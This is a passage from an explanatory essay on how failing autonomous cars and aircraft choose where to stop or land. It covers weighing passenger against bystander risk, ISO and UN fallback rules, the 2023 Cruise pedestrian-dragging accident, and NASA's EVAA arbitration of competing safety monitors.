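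Under equal counting, the choice depends on how full the aircraft is, which is awkward. With one passenger, the river has a total of 0.151 and the car park 0.18, so the air taxi ditches. With two, the totals are 0.301 and 0.21, so it heads for the car park, and the second passenger's presence puts the shoppers there in more danger. This follows from valuing each life the same, and the shoppers' own risk from a car park landing doesn't depend on who is aboard. But the shoppers gain nothing from the flight, so the case for giving them some extra weight is as strong here as on the road.

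The planner for Prague in effect puts bystanders strictly first. It minimises casualties on the ground and has no term for anyone aboard, although a Cessna 172 has four seats. If no airport were in reach, it could choose an empty site where no one could land safely. Sláma and colleagues present their work as a step towards passenger flights over cities, and for that purpose the omission is serious. Adding the occupants' chance of survival at each site would be straightforward in principle, but the numbers would be hard to get, because few people have measured how survivable a forced landing on a car park is in an aircraft that has barely entered service.

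Their paper also describes the best-known forced landing in a city. In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of birds after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost thrust in both engines. The pilots were too low to reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived, and nobody on the ground was hurt. The river was the right choice under any of the three rules, partly because the crew flew the approach well and boats were close by. An air taxi's software should not assume that landing on any other river would be as survivable.

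Operators could avoid much of the conflict by flying only where a site that is good for both groups is always within reach, but this would restrict where they can fly. In the finest-grained Prague simulation that finished, an aircraft without thrust could reach an airport from only about 60% of the sampled positions and headings up to 500 metres. Most of the others were presumably at low altitudes, which every flight must pass through after takeoff and before landing. More emergency landing pads would help there, as would spare motors and batteries that let a damaged air taxi stay up for another minute.

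## Stopping a failing car and who bears the remaining risk

Unlike a crippled aircraft, a failing car can stop. Stopping ends most of the danger from the car's own motion, but it leaves an obstacle on the road that other people have to brake for, walk around or tow away.

### What "minimal risk" means

SAE International, the engineering society that defined the levels of driving automation, sets out the basic terms in J3016. *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024), an international standard, uses nearly the same wording. In both, the minimal risk condition (MRC) is the stable, stopped state that fallback is meant to reach when a trip cannot or should not continue, to reduce the risk of a crash. A minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) is the driving that brings the vehicle to that state.

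The definition requires only that stopping reduce the risk, not that it achieve the lowest risk available, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. In January 2020, BSI's own definition described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but by June it required only a reduced risk of a crash. The weaker wording is easier to defend, since a damaged car can't search the whole road for the safest spot. But it also allows almost any stop to qualify if driving on would have been worse.

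The requirement to stop is fairly new. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, 2019) gives an earlier definition of "minimal risk condition" that mentions only "a condition", without requiring the vehicle to stop. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the current term also covers what the vehicle does after it stops, so it includes the use of hazard lights as well as the stopping location.

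ISO treats the manoeuvre as a last resort. If a car can wait out a problem and then drive on, it makes a temporary stop instead. Once a manoeuvre begins, the driving system can't return to normal operation by itself. It aims for the safest stop it can achieve, which is often not the quickest, and it may break traffic rules to do so, such as by stopping in a lane. Collision avoidance keeps running throughout, so a car that is slowing gently can still brake hard for a pedestrian if it can still detect her.

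Some faults disable the driving system altogether. ISO leaves these to a separate vehicle function, the "failure mitigation strategy", which brings the car to a controlled stop on its existing path.

### Three ways to stop

The standard divides manoeuvres into two kinds of stop in a traffic lane and one on the shoulder.

| Type | What the car does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Straight stop | Slows down without following the lane | Brakes and enough stability to keep the car straight |
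| 2. In-lane stop | Slows down while steering along its lane | Brakes, steering and some way of locating the lane |
| 3. Road-shoulder stop | Leaves the traffic lanes and stops beside them | All of these, plus power to keep moving and a view of the shoulder and any lanes in between |

The difference between the first two types matters most on bends. A car travelling at 90 km/h that brakes at 4 metres per second squared (m/s²) needs about 78 metres to stop. If it goes straight on at a bend with a radius of 500 metres, it ends up about 6 metres off course, more than the width of a lane. At 30 km/h it would stop in under 9 metres and drift by less than 10 centimetres. A straight stop is therefore tolerable for a slow shuttle but can send a fast car into oncoming traffic.

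To stop in its lane, a car must find the lane's edges. It usually uses painted lines, but where they are missing, ISO lets it use crash barriers, magnetic markers or its position on a digital map. Maps can be wrong, and a map error contributed to the Cruise accident described below.

ISO's general principle is that the system selects the most appropriate type of stop to reduce the risk, given the state of the car and the traffic around it. The standard also allows the system to switch to another type partway through. For example, a car heading for the shoulder that can no longer detect it could stop in its lane instead.

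The 2024 standard gives detailed requirements and tests only for the two simplest types. ISO registered a second part, on shoulder stops, in August 2024. China has gone further in law. Its mandatory standard of July 2026 requires level 3 systems, which rely on a human to take over when asked, to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

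#### When to start

The ISO standard does not cover how a system detects a failure or decides to begin a manoeuvre. ISO explains that many events can trigger a manoeuvre and that the industry has no general agreement on how to classify them. This is a large omission, because starting too early also causes problems. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis drove 300 km a day and wrongly began a manoeuvre once every 10,000 km, the fleet would leave 30 working cars stranded every day.

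Companies therefore write their own scales. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis in San Francisco, used five "degraded states", which appear in the investigation reports that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator:

1. With a harmless fault, the car finishes its shift.
2. With a tolerable fault in a safety system, it completes its trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot.
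3. With a fault that puts its ability to drive at risk, it pulls over at the side of the road.
4. After losing part of its main driving system, it slows gradually while steering clear of junctions and other high-risk places.
5. After losing all of its main driving system, it stops quickly in its lane.

This scale ranks faults by how well the car can still drive, which is a sensible starting point because a fault limits which stops the car can make. But the scale doesn't account for who a stop would endanger. It prescribes the same stop for a car in the fifth state whether the car is alone on an empty street or just past a blind bend with a coach behind it.

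### For whom the risk is minimal

ISO describes the manoeuvre as providing safety for "all passengers and other road users". It puts neither group first, and its definition treats the risk of a crash as a single quantity, without distinguishing who bears it. In practice, each type of stop divides that risk differently between passengers and other road users.

| Stop | Occupants | Following traffic | Pedestrians and cyclists | Emergency services |
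|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Someone may hit the car from behind, or from the side if it has drifted across a lane | Has to avoid a car that may block two lanes | The car may run onto a pavement or cycle lane on a bend | May find the whole road blocked |
| In-lane stop | Someone may hit the car from behind, and getting out is dangerous | Has to brake or change lanes suddenly | Have to go around the car, which hides them from other drivers | Have to work in a live lane or find a way past |
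| Shoulder stop | Safer once the car has stopped, but exposed on the way there | Has to make room as the car crosses lanes | Anyone already on the shoulder is in the car's path | Work farther from traffic, but lose part of a route around a jam |

The last entry follows from ISO's definition of a shoulder, which includes letting emergency vehicles bypass congestion. Stopping on the shoulder is usually better for everyone in the table except people already there, such as a driver changing a tyre.

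Warning other people reduces the danger of all three. According to GlobalAutoRegs, experts preparing the UN rules broadly agreed that a vehicle should signal to other road users when it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. The signal helps drivers who have time to respond, but does little if a lorry is ten metres behind.

### Stop now, or drive 400 metres

The driverless car with two passengers has lost its forward sensors on a motorway. Suppose it still has short-range sensors at the front and a good map. The hard shoulder is closed for roadworks but reopens 400 metres ahead. The car can stop now in its lane, or continue at 40 km/h for 36 seconds and pull onto the shoulder. The figures that follow are invented.

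- If it stops in the lane, there is a 1% chance that another vehicle hits it before the police close the lane. Such a crash kills 0.4 of the two passengers on average, and 0.1 people in the other vehicle.
- If it drives on, there is a 0.4% chance that it hits somebody it cannot see, either on the way or on the shoulder. That kills 0.04 passengers and 0.3 other people on average.
- If it drives on, there is also a 0.15% chance that another vehicle hits it from behind, before or after it stops, with the same consequences as a crash in the lane.
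- Helping a car in the lane kills 20 police officers or recovery workers per 100,000 call-outs, compared with 5 for a car on the shoulder.

| Expected deaths per 100,000 such failures | Stop in lane | Drive to shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 400 | 76 |
| People in vehicles that hit the car from behind | 100 | 15 |
| People ahead or on the shoulder | 0 | 120 |
| Police and recovery workers | 20 | 5 |
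| All bystanders | 120 | 140 |
| Total | 520 | 216 |

A car programmed to count everyone equally or to put its occupants first drives to the shoulder. One programmed to put bystanders strictly first stops in the lane, which saves 20 bystanders per 100,000 failures but harms 324 more passengers. That is a poor exchange, but the argument for giving bystanders some extra weight still has force, because the 120 people in the third row of the table were in no danger until the car kept moving.

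The answer depends mainly on how well the car can still detect what is ahead. With these figures, driving on carries less total risk until the chance of hitting somebody ahead exceeds about 1.3%. Under a strict rule for bystanders, the limit is about 0.33%. The assumed 0.4% lies between these limits, and a car whose main sensors have just failed can't estimate the chance to within a factor of four. A designer could reasonably decide beforehand by testing the car with each sensor disabled and setting a maximum distance and speed for each case. If the remaining sensors passed such a test at 40 km/h, driving on for 400 metres would be acceptable. Without that test, stopping would be the safer default on a quiet road, though not necessarily on a busy motorway at night.

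At 100 km/h the drive takes 14 seconds, which shortens the exposure to traffic behind, but the car is far less able to stop for whatever its short-range sensors detect.

### Fallback under the 2026 UN rules

ISO has detailed requirements for how a car must stop but none for when it must begin. The UN rules for driverless vehicles, which governments adopted in June 2026, set out when a system must reach a stopped state but not how or where it stops, according to the draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The guidance expects the car to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights flashing. Neither ISO nor the UN gives manufacturers a firm rule for choosing between stopping in a lane and stopping on a shoulder when the car could reach both.

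A June 2026 amendment requires manufacturers to explain part of their choice by describing how each automated feature responds to failures, whether through fallback, duplicate systems, different kinds of system or the removal of automated functions, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The experts had planned to explain fallback more fully in the guidance, but in April 2026 they recommended leaving one explanation out because they had not fully explored how two classes of automated vehicle would differ, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance could be adopted in March 2027.

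#### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

The UN rules call the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020) records that the experts preferred to describe the risk as "minimal" rather than "minimum", because the manoeuvre responds to road conditions and the best available solutions. In spring 2026 they replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one of the draft's tables with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs gives no reason for the change. "Mitigated" describes the requirement better, since it means only that some of the risk has gone, and that may be why the experts chose it.

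#### What the 4 m/s² applies to

The same amendment finalised a deceleration figure of 4 m/s² that was previously in square brackets, which usually mark an undecided value. The figure appears in two rows of a table in an annex on test scenarios and behavioural competencies (the driving skills a system has to show), so it seems to be a benchmark for judging fallback in particular situations rather than a cap on all emergency braking.

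The figure affects who is at risk. Suppose the failing car and a lorry behind it are both travelling at 90 km/h. If the lorry driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², the lorry needs 100 metres to stop.

| The car's deceleration | Car's stopping distance | Gap the lorry needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 78 m | 22 m |
| 8 m/s² | 39 m | 61 m |

Gentler braking protects the lorry driver and the car's own passengers by making it less likely that the lorry will hit the car from behind. It also adds 39 metres to the stopping distance, which endangers anyone standing ahead. This trade-off is worthwhile if the sensors can still detect obstacles on the road, because collision avoidance can override the gentle stop. If the forward sensors can't detect obstacles, that override won't work, and a harder stop might be justified when the road behind is clear.

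#### Stops that nobody has to report

The rules also require manufacturers to report certain incidents, including a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the text does not require a report when the car reaches that condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts with other road users occur along the way. SAE added that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe stopping place.

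A robotaxi that stopped across the doors of a fire station would therefore count as a success under this duty. If it caused a crash, other reporting duties would presumably apply, but a near miss might not appear in the official figures. The lack of a definition is a fair objection to making companies report every bad stop. Regulators could avoid this problem by asking for the location and duration of every stop in a live lane and judging for themselves which were unsafe.

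### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

The best-documented case of a minimal risk manoeuvre hurting someone happened at the junction of 5th and Market Streets in San Francisco at about 9.29 p.m. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. The times in the table come from Exponent's report, supplemented by Koopman's analysis of it.

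| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit the pedestrian | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman steps onto the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The Cruise car is approaching on a green light at about 9 km/h and speeding up |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. It is now travelling at about 22 km/h |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocks her way |
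| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits her at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer, at 31 km/h |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| 5.8 | Its wheel sensors disagree, and it enters a degraded state and starts to slow |
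| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 6 metres farther on |

The car had no passengers and no safety driver. The Nissan's driver fled.

#### What the car perceived

The car had tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute. It predicted that she would be clear of its lane by the time it arrived, so it kept accelerating towards the crossing. Koopman thinks this may have broken a Californian rule requiring drivers to slow down for pedestrians there. The car's predictions for the woman and the Nissan became consistent with a collision almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her. But the software checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they might hit each other.

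After the Nissan struck her, the autonomous car recognised her only intermittently. It braked because it detected something in the road, which its designers had programmed it to treat as a possible person. This precaution worked as intended, but too late to stop the car from hitting her.

Exponent's findings on whether the car could have avoided hitting the woman are hard to reconcile. Its summary concludes that a collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Yet its braking calculation shows that a brake command 0.78 seconds before the car hit her would have prevented contact, and the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that point. Its finding about human drivers is better supported. It estimates that a human driver would have needed 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react after she landed in the lane, and more than another second to stop.

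#### Why it pulled over

Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision based partly on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact occurred. It treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable road user. After a frontal impact with one, the car made an emergency stop. After a side impact, which the software classed as less severe, the car made an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre meant to take it out of active traffic.

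The software located the impact using its tracking data from just before it happened. By then the woman was so close that the car's bodywork hid most of her from the relevant lidar sensors. They detected only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact.

After that wrong choice, a second error made the car move. The car was already in the outermost lane, so an outermost lane stop should have required it only to stay where it was. But its digital map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software classified the car as not yet in an acceptable place to stop. By then the car had been stationary for about a twentieth of a second.

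Nothing then checked the space under the car. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car drove on at up to 12 km/h until her body's resistance made the wheels slip. The slip put the car into a degraded state, without which it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed, but this means only that the components worked as designed. The car pulled over because its software treated its initial classification of the impact as certain. The rule for frontal impacts would have kept the car still, and no one at Cruise had decided that clearing a lane mattered more than a pedestrian's life. The car was empty, so pulling over could not protect an occupant, and it would probably have done little for the traffic behind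 because the Nissan was stopped in the next lane.

Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it knows where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath, and that a short wait for remote staff is worth the disruption. A rough calculation with invented figures supports him. Suppose that after the car hits a person there is a 1 in 20 chance that she is under it, and that moving would then add a 20% chance of killing her. Moving therefore adds 0.01 expected deaths. If waiting two minutes on a city street brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of a rear-end crash that kills 0.02 people on average, waiting adds 0.00002. Waiting would still be better if this comparison were off by a factor of a hundred. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking.

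#### What followed

Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, while the car was still dragging her, and one operator later recalled seeing and hearing the bumps. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. Rescuers arrived about eight minutes after the impact and asked the remote staff to keep the car still so they could free her. Cruise first classed the accident as minor and raised it to the most serious level about two hours later.

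By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings that day with state and federal regulators, Cruise played or tried to play the full video without mentioning the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Journalists saw only a clip that ended before the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, but found that the evidence did not establish deliberate deception. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, cautions that the firm's clients were both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

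California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, stopped driverless rides in all its markets, lost its chief executive and cut 24% of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Quinn Emanuel blames the suspension on how Cruise handled its regulators. That is probably right, but telling regulators everything on the first morning would not have fixed the manoeuvre, and Cruise's cars might still have dragged the next person they ran over.

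### When a whole fleet stops

Koopman suggests that designers might have wanted the car to move off so quickly partly because Cruise had drawn heavy criticism in the preceding months for robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic, including a long line of them that clogged streets in San Francisco's North Beach in August 2023. Clearing the lane quickly reduces delay for thousands of drivers, but it harms the rare pedestrian who is under a car.

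Stopping and waiting also harms other road users when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put traffic lights out across much of San Francisco, and Waymo robotaxis stopped at dark junctions and added to the jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day. It said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that replies were slow. Waymo said it would give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

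These cars were not broken, and in ISO's terms a car waiting for an answer has only stopped temporarily. But it can still block an ambulance behind it, just as a broken car would.

Remote help can run out quickly when many cars need it at once. Suppose 800 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes a person 30 seconds to answer. Seven people can just about keep up. If a power cut makes every car send a request every five minutes, the company needs 80 people. With 20 on duty, the queue grows until the power returns or the cars stop sending requests.

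Rules written for one car don't account for the combined effect of many cars stopping at once. A single stopped robotaxi usually poses little risk because traffic can go around it, and software that calculates expected harm separately for each car relies on this being possible. When fifty cars stop in the same district, they block the ways around, and the total harm is much more than fifty times that of one stopped car. People waiting for an ambulance or a fire engine, who may be nowhere near the road, bear much of that harm.

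Koopman thinks a backup driver in each car would have prevented or eased many mass strandings. That would work, but the service would no longer be driverless. A less drastic precaution is to keep enough people nearby to move stranded cars, and to limit the fleet to a size that they and the remote staff can handle when many cars are stranded at once. The software could also avoid stopping in the middle of a junction or in front of a fire station whenever the car can still roll a few metres further, unless it has just hit someone.

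## Deciding which hazard takes control

An aircraft in trouble, unlike a stranded car, has to keep moving until it lands, and it may face several hazards at once that require different manoeuvres. Suppose a delivery drone with a weak motor is flying beside a ridge. It should turn left to avoid the rising ground on its right, but a light aeroplane with two people aboard is approaching from the left, so it should also turn right. A no-fly boundary lies straight ahead, and the drone should land within two minutes because of its motor. Averaging the two turns would send it over the boundary. Its software has to base the manoeuvre on one hazard and accept more danger from the others.

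### Run-time assurance

Developers usually get flight software approved by showing, before it flies, that they built and tested every part to strict rules. This works badly for software that learns from data, or for a bought-in autopilot whose code only the seller can inspect. Run-time assurance lets such software fly the aircraft while simpler, trusted software monitors it and takes over near a safety limit. ASTM International, a standards body, first approved a standard for this method, F3269, in 2017. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), has four trusted components:

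1. An *input manager* checks the sensor data. For example, it rejects a compass heading of 400 degrees.
2. A *safety monitor* compares the aircraft's behaviour with a trigger threshold.
3. One or more *recovery functions* supply a safe manoeuvre.
4. A *switch* connects exactly one source of commands to the aircraft at any time.

The monitor has to trigger before the vehicle reaches the limit. If a drone flying at 20 metres per second needs one second to react and 40 metres to turn, the monitor must act at least 60 metres before a no-fly boundary. Adding a 20-metre margin would move the trigger to 80 metres. A wider margin makes a breach less likely but interrupts more flights that were in no danger, so the standard advises designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms.

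The method protects an aircraft only in conditions that the standard calls its coverage:

coverage = (*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …)

Each *R* is the set of conditions that one recovery function can handle, and each *M* is the set in which one monitor can detect trouble. At least one recovery function and one monitor have to work. A fault can shrink the coverage in flight. For example, a drone that can no longer climb loses every recovery that depends on climbing. The standard recommends that a recovery function report when it is unavailable so that the monitor can choose another. If none is left, the aircraft is outside the standard's scope, although it may still be able to choose what it hits.

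An aircraft with several monitors also needs an arbitrator to choose between conflicting recommendations. The standard requires a priority scheme and suggests, as one possibility, choosing the recovery with the lowest-risk outcome. It doesn't specify how to measure that risk or whose risk counts. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain that the working group deliberately left the implementation open, and they call for more detailed research on arbitration. A company could therefore comply with the arbitration clauses while ranking its drone above a bystander, though the wider safety assessment would presumably prevent this.

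### From fighter jets to the Moral Compass

NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) is an unusually explicit attempt at arbitration. It grew out of a system that keeps fighter pilots from flying into the ground, which engineers began researching in the 1980s. That earlier system predicts the aircraft's escape path and compares it with the terrain. If the pilot doesn't react, it takes control at the last possible moment, pulls the aircraft clear and hands control back. Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* reports that the US Air Force equipped its F-16s with the system in 2014 and 2015. Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) reported that it had saved ten aircraft and eleven pilots by May 2021.

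The system intervenes late because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off software that kept interrupting them. It also deals with only one hazard. Mark Skoog, who led the autonomy work at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center in California, told Aviation Week that adding more monitors risks a "force fight", in which one steers away from an aeroplane and another steers away from the rocks beside it. EVAA settles such conflicts as follows:

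1. Each monitor watches for one kind of hazard, such as terrain, other aircraft or a no-fly boundary.
2. It predicts where the available escape manoeuvres would lead and how soon it would have to begin one.
3. It calculates the consequence of *not* being given control, using weights from a set of "rules of behaviour".
4. A central function called the Moral Compass compares these consequences and gives control to the monitor that reports the highest.
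5. A coupler translates the chosen manoeuvre into commands for the particular autopilot.
6. Once the danger has passed, control returns to the mission software, or to another monitor that still needs it.

Despite its name, the Moral Compass only picks the largest number. The moral judgement is in the rules of behaviour, which a regulator or another authority over the airspace would supply.

NASA used its own ordering during development. NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* explains that human safety comes before damage to property, and property before the mission. Slides by Skoog, in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, grade three of the hazards:

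| What the monitor prevents | Consequence if it fails |
|---|---|
| A collision with another aircraft | Loss of life |
| A collision with the ground | Loss of property |
| Flying too close to another aircraft | A breach of expected behaviour |

Under this grading, the drone may hit the ground to avoid hitting an aeroplane. NASA acknowledges that EVAA may sometimes let the drone be damaged or destroyed to avoid a piloted aircraft.

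Hook and Skoog's architecture diagram shows a second switch for forced landing. It appears to let a forced-landing system take over guidance from the mission software when the aircraft's health deteriorates. The collision monitors can still interrupt the forced-landing system, which makes sense because an aircraft gliding towards a field may meet another aircraft on the way. But every landing ends with an approach to the ground, so the software also needs a rule for when the ground-collision monitor should stop intervening.

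#### One conflict, second by second

The drone beside the ridge shows how control would pass between monitors. The scores below are invented, but their order follows NASA's grading. A breach of the no-fly boundary scores 5.

| Time | Consequences reported | Monitor in control | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Too close to the aeroplane: 1 | Separation | Turns right, away from the aeroplane |
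| 6 seconds | Hitting the ridge: 10; too close: 1 | Ground collision | Turns left and climbs, slowly because of the weak motor |
| 9 seconds | Hitting the aeroplane: 100; hitting the ridge: 10 | Air collision | Turns right and descends |
| 12 seconds | None | None | Hits the ridge |

The drone is wrecked and both people in the aeroplane are safe, which is the right choice at nine seconds, when the drone must hit one or the other. The result would be the same if the scores were 4, 3, 2 and 1, because the Moral Compass picks the highest consequence without adding the others. The size of a weight matters only if it changes the order. In practice, EVAA works much like a strict ranking, even though its designers speak of weighting consequences.

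The grading assumes that nobody is on the ridge. If walkers were there, hitting the ground could also mean loss of life, and the software would need information about them. Skoog's slides on the later version include a monitor for avoiding people. The grading would also need to change for an aircraft with occupants. NASA tried the ground-collision software in a simulated Cirrus SR22, a small passenger aeroplane, and hitting a mountain would probably kill everyone aboard. The ground and air monitors would then both report a risk of loss of life, so the rules would have to compare the number of people at risk or the likelihood of each crash.

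### What NASA tested, and what became of it

Flight tests of the first version began in May 2017 on a small drone. Skoog's team wanted to see how monitors not designed to work together would interact. In one demonstration, the drone followed a set route near a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone, and the software had to pass control between the route follower, the boundary monitor and the ground-collision monitor. Skoog lists the resolution of these conflicts among the project's accomplishments. His slides do not give the number of attempts or failures, so the tests are evidence that the handovers can work in flight but do not show how reliable they are.

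The next phase was Resilient Autonomy, a joint project with the FAA and the US Department of Defense. NASA planned to test the software on a 120-pound drone that takes off vertically and then flies like an aeroplane. NASA would add functions in four stages, starting with sensors that only fed data to EVAA and ending with forced landing, route replanning and health monitors. The COVID-19 pandemic stopped the flights, so the team moved to simulators, some of them in engineers' homes.

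NASA considers the simulator results very promising. It later reported that the software avoided mid-air collisions at a rate well above the standards then under consideration for small drones. The forced-landing system matched or outperformed pilots choosing a site by eye in rural and wilderness areas, but this comparison leaves out cities, where choosing a site is hardest. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), the project's own report, states that EVAA resolved conflicts between simultaneous hazards and could handle some complex situations better than a human.

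NASA has since ended the project. Warwick reports in *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software* that NASA delivered the software to several other agencies and that Alaskan bush pilots were among those considering it. Skoog now leads Level 5 Autonomy Labs, which is building a successor with Shield AI, a maker of software for military aircraft.

*Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025), Shield AI's account of that work, describes three flights in 2025. In June the ground-collision software gave correct "Pull Up" warnings on a Cessna 170. In August it took over from Shield AI's mission software on a remote-controlled aircraft that was heading for simulated terrain. In November another aircraft, with traffic on its right and terrain to avoid, turned left and climbed clear of both.

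The November flight comes closest to the case of the drone beside the ridge, but one manoeuvre met both monitors' requirements, so the flight did not test whether the software would wreck its own aircraft to spare another. The traffic monitor only kept a standard distance from other aircraft, and a separate monitor for imminent air collisions was still to come. Shield AI planned to offer the whole system to customers by mid-2026.

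### Where the highest consequence can mislead

#### One escape can create the next danger

In the table, the separation monitor turned the drone towards the ridge because it responded only to the aeroplane. Slowing down at that moment might have kept the drone clear of both, but this was no longer possible by the time the more important monitors took over.

Even within one category of harm, acting on the highest single consequence may not give the best result. Suppose three monitors would prevent 10, 8 and 7 units of property damage, respectively. The first requires a left turn, while the other two require a right turn. The Moral Compass turns left, which prevents 10 units of damage but allows 15, whereas a right turn would have allowed only 10.

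*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of these methods, describes the alternative, an integrated system that accounts for all the hazards before it chooses a manoeuvre. For example, an air-collision system with terrain data can discard any escape that would hit a hillside, and a boundary system can relax its limit when another aircraft is close. The fighter programme developed a combined system for ground and air collisions.

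Skoog replies that one algorithm covering every hazard would become as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it was meant to supervise. Separate monitors are easier to test, and he compares them to a pilot who checks the ground and then the air traffic. They are also easier to extend. EVAA came to use the same code to avoid aircraft, terrain, obstacles and airspace, and Skoog estimated that his team could add weather avoidance in a simulator within four weeks.

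That is a strong argument for keeping the monitors separate, but they can still share information. One of Skoog's later diagrams includes a list of "non-viable maneuvers by consequence", which suggests that each monitor could send the others the escapes it rules out and how bad each would be. The separation monitor could then rule out a right turn into the ridge and command a slowdown instead. This adds some complexity, but much less than a single algorithm would. When every escape is bad, the software still has to rank the consequences.

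#### Severity without probability

A consequence score may also not show how likely the harm is. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the drone will hit the aeroplane and kill both people aboard, which is 0.0002 expected deaths. Unless the drone lands now, there is also a 1 in 20 chance that its motor will fail over a busy street and kill one person, which is 0.05 expected deaths. Software that compared only severity would deal with the aeroplane first, because two deaths are worse than one, even though the expected deaths on the street are 250 times higher.

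The design partly addresses this objection, because a monitor sends a request for control only when its hazard is imminent. The F-16 system waits until a crash is nearly certain without a pull-up, so probability hardly matters by then. This works well for a mountain, which doesn't move, but less well for another pilot, who may turn away unprompted, or for a motor that could last another ten seconds or ten minutes.

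NASA may also have included probability in the scores. Skoog's slides call the method "risk-based decision making", and NASA later described the Moral Compass as "weighing the odds of safety". If so, all the monitors have to estimate probability the same way. A monitor that consistently overestimated danger would take control too often, and the Moral Compass would have no way to detect the error.

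#### Who writes the rules of behaviour

Skoog emphasises that EVAA lets a regulator set the weights instead of dictating them. He accepts that people weigh consequences differently, as when a driver decides whether to swerve for a cat. During his flight tests, some people worried about disturbing wild animals, and he thought the drone's rules should include their concern.

The rules could change during a flight. Graham Warwick, one of Skoog's interviewers at Aviation Week, imagined a drone crossing rural Oklahoma and loading a local authority's rules on noise and privacy as it entered Tulsa's airspace. Local rules would suit noise, which matters more over houses than over desert, but they would be a poor way to decide whether a drone may endanger a person to save itself, because someone on one side of a city boundary would have less protection than a neighbour on the other. A national regulator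 could fix the order of life, property and mission, and let local authorities set only the rules below them. The designers of rulebooks for driverless cars proposed a similar division.

Leaving the weights open makes them easier to inspect than in the landing-site planners described earlier, which put them inside a cost formula. Anyone who can read EVAA's rules of behaviour can see that avoiding loss of life comes first. But the same certified software will run a bad set of rules just as reliably, so the rules need approval as well as the architecture.

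### NASA Langley's risk table

Another NASA centre, Langley in Virginia, took a slower and more statistical approach. In *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, Ancel, Young and colleagues (2022) describe software for an eight-rotor drone. About once a second, the software estimates the probability of losing control, navigation, research power or either of two radio links. It uses a Bayesian network, a model that combines uncertain evidence, such as battery temperature and motor speed, into one probability.

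For loss of control, the software also predicts where the drone would fall and how likely it would be to kill or seriously injure someone not involved in the flight. This estimate draws on mobile-phone data, the strength of roofs, and records from badge readers at Langley. A table then gives the response:

| Chance of losing control | Casualty chance below 25% | 25% to 50% | 50% to 75% | 75% or more |
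|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Land now | Land now | Land now | Land now |
| 10% to 50% | Continue | Return | Return | Land now |
| 1% to 10% | Continue | Return | Return | Return |
| Below 1% | Continue | Continue | Continue | Ask the operator or continue |

"Return" means flying back to the launch point or landing at a prepared site. The table gives no value to the drone itself, and it accounts for both probability and severity.

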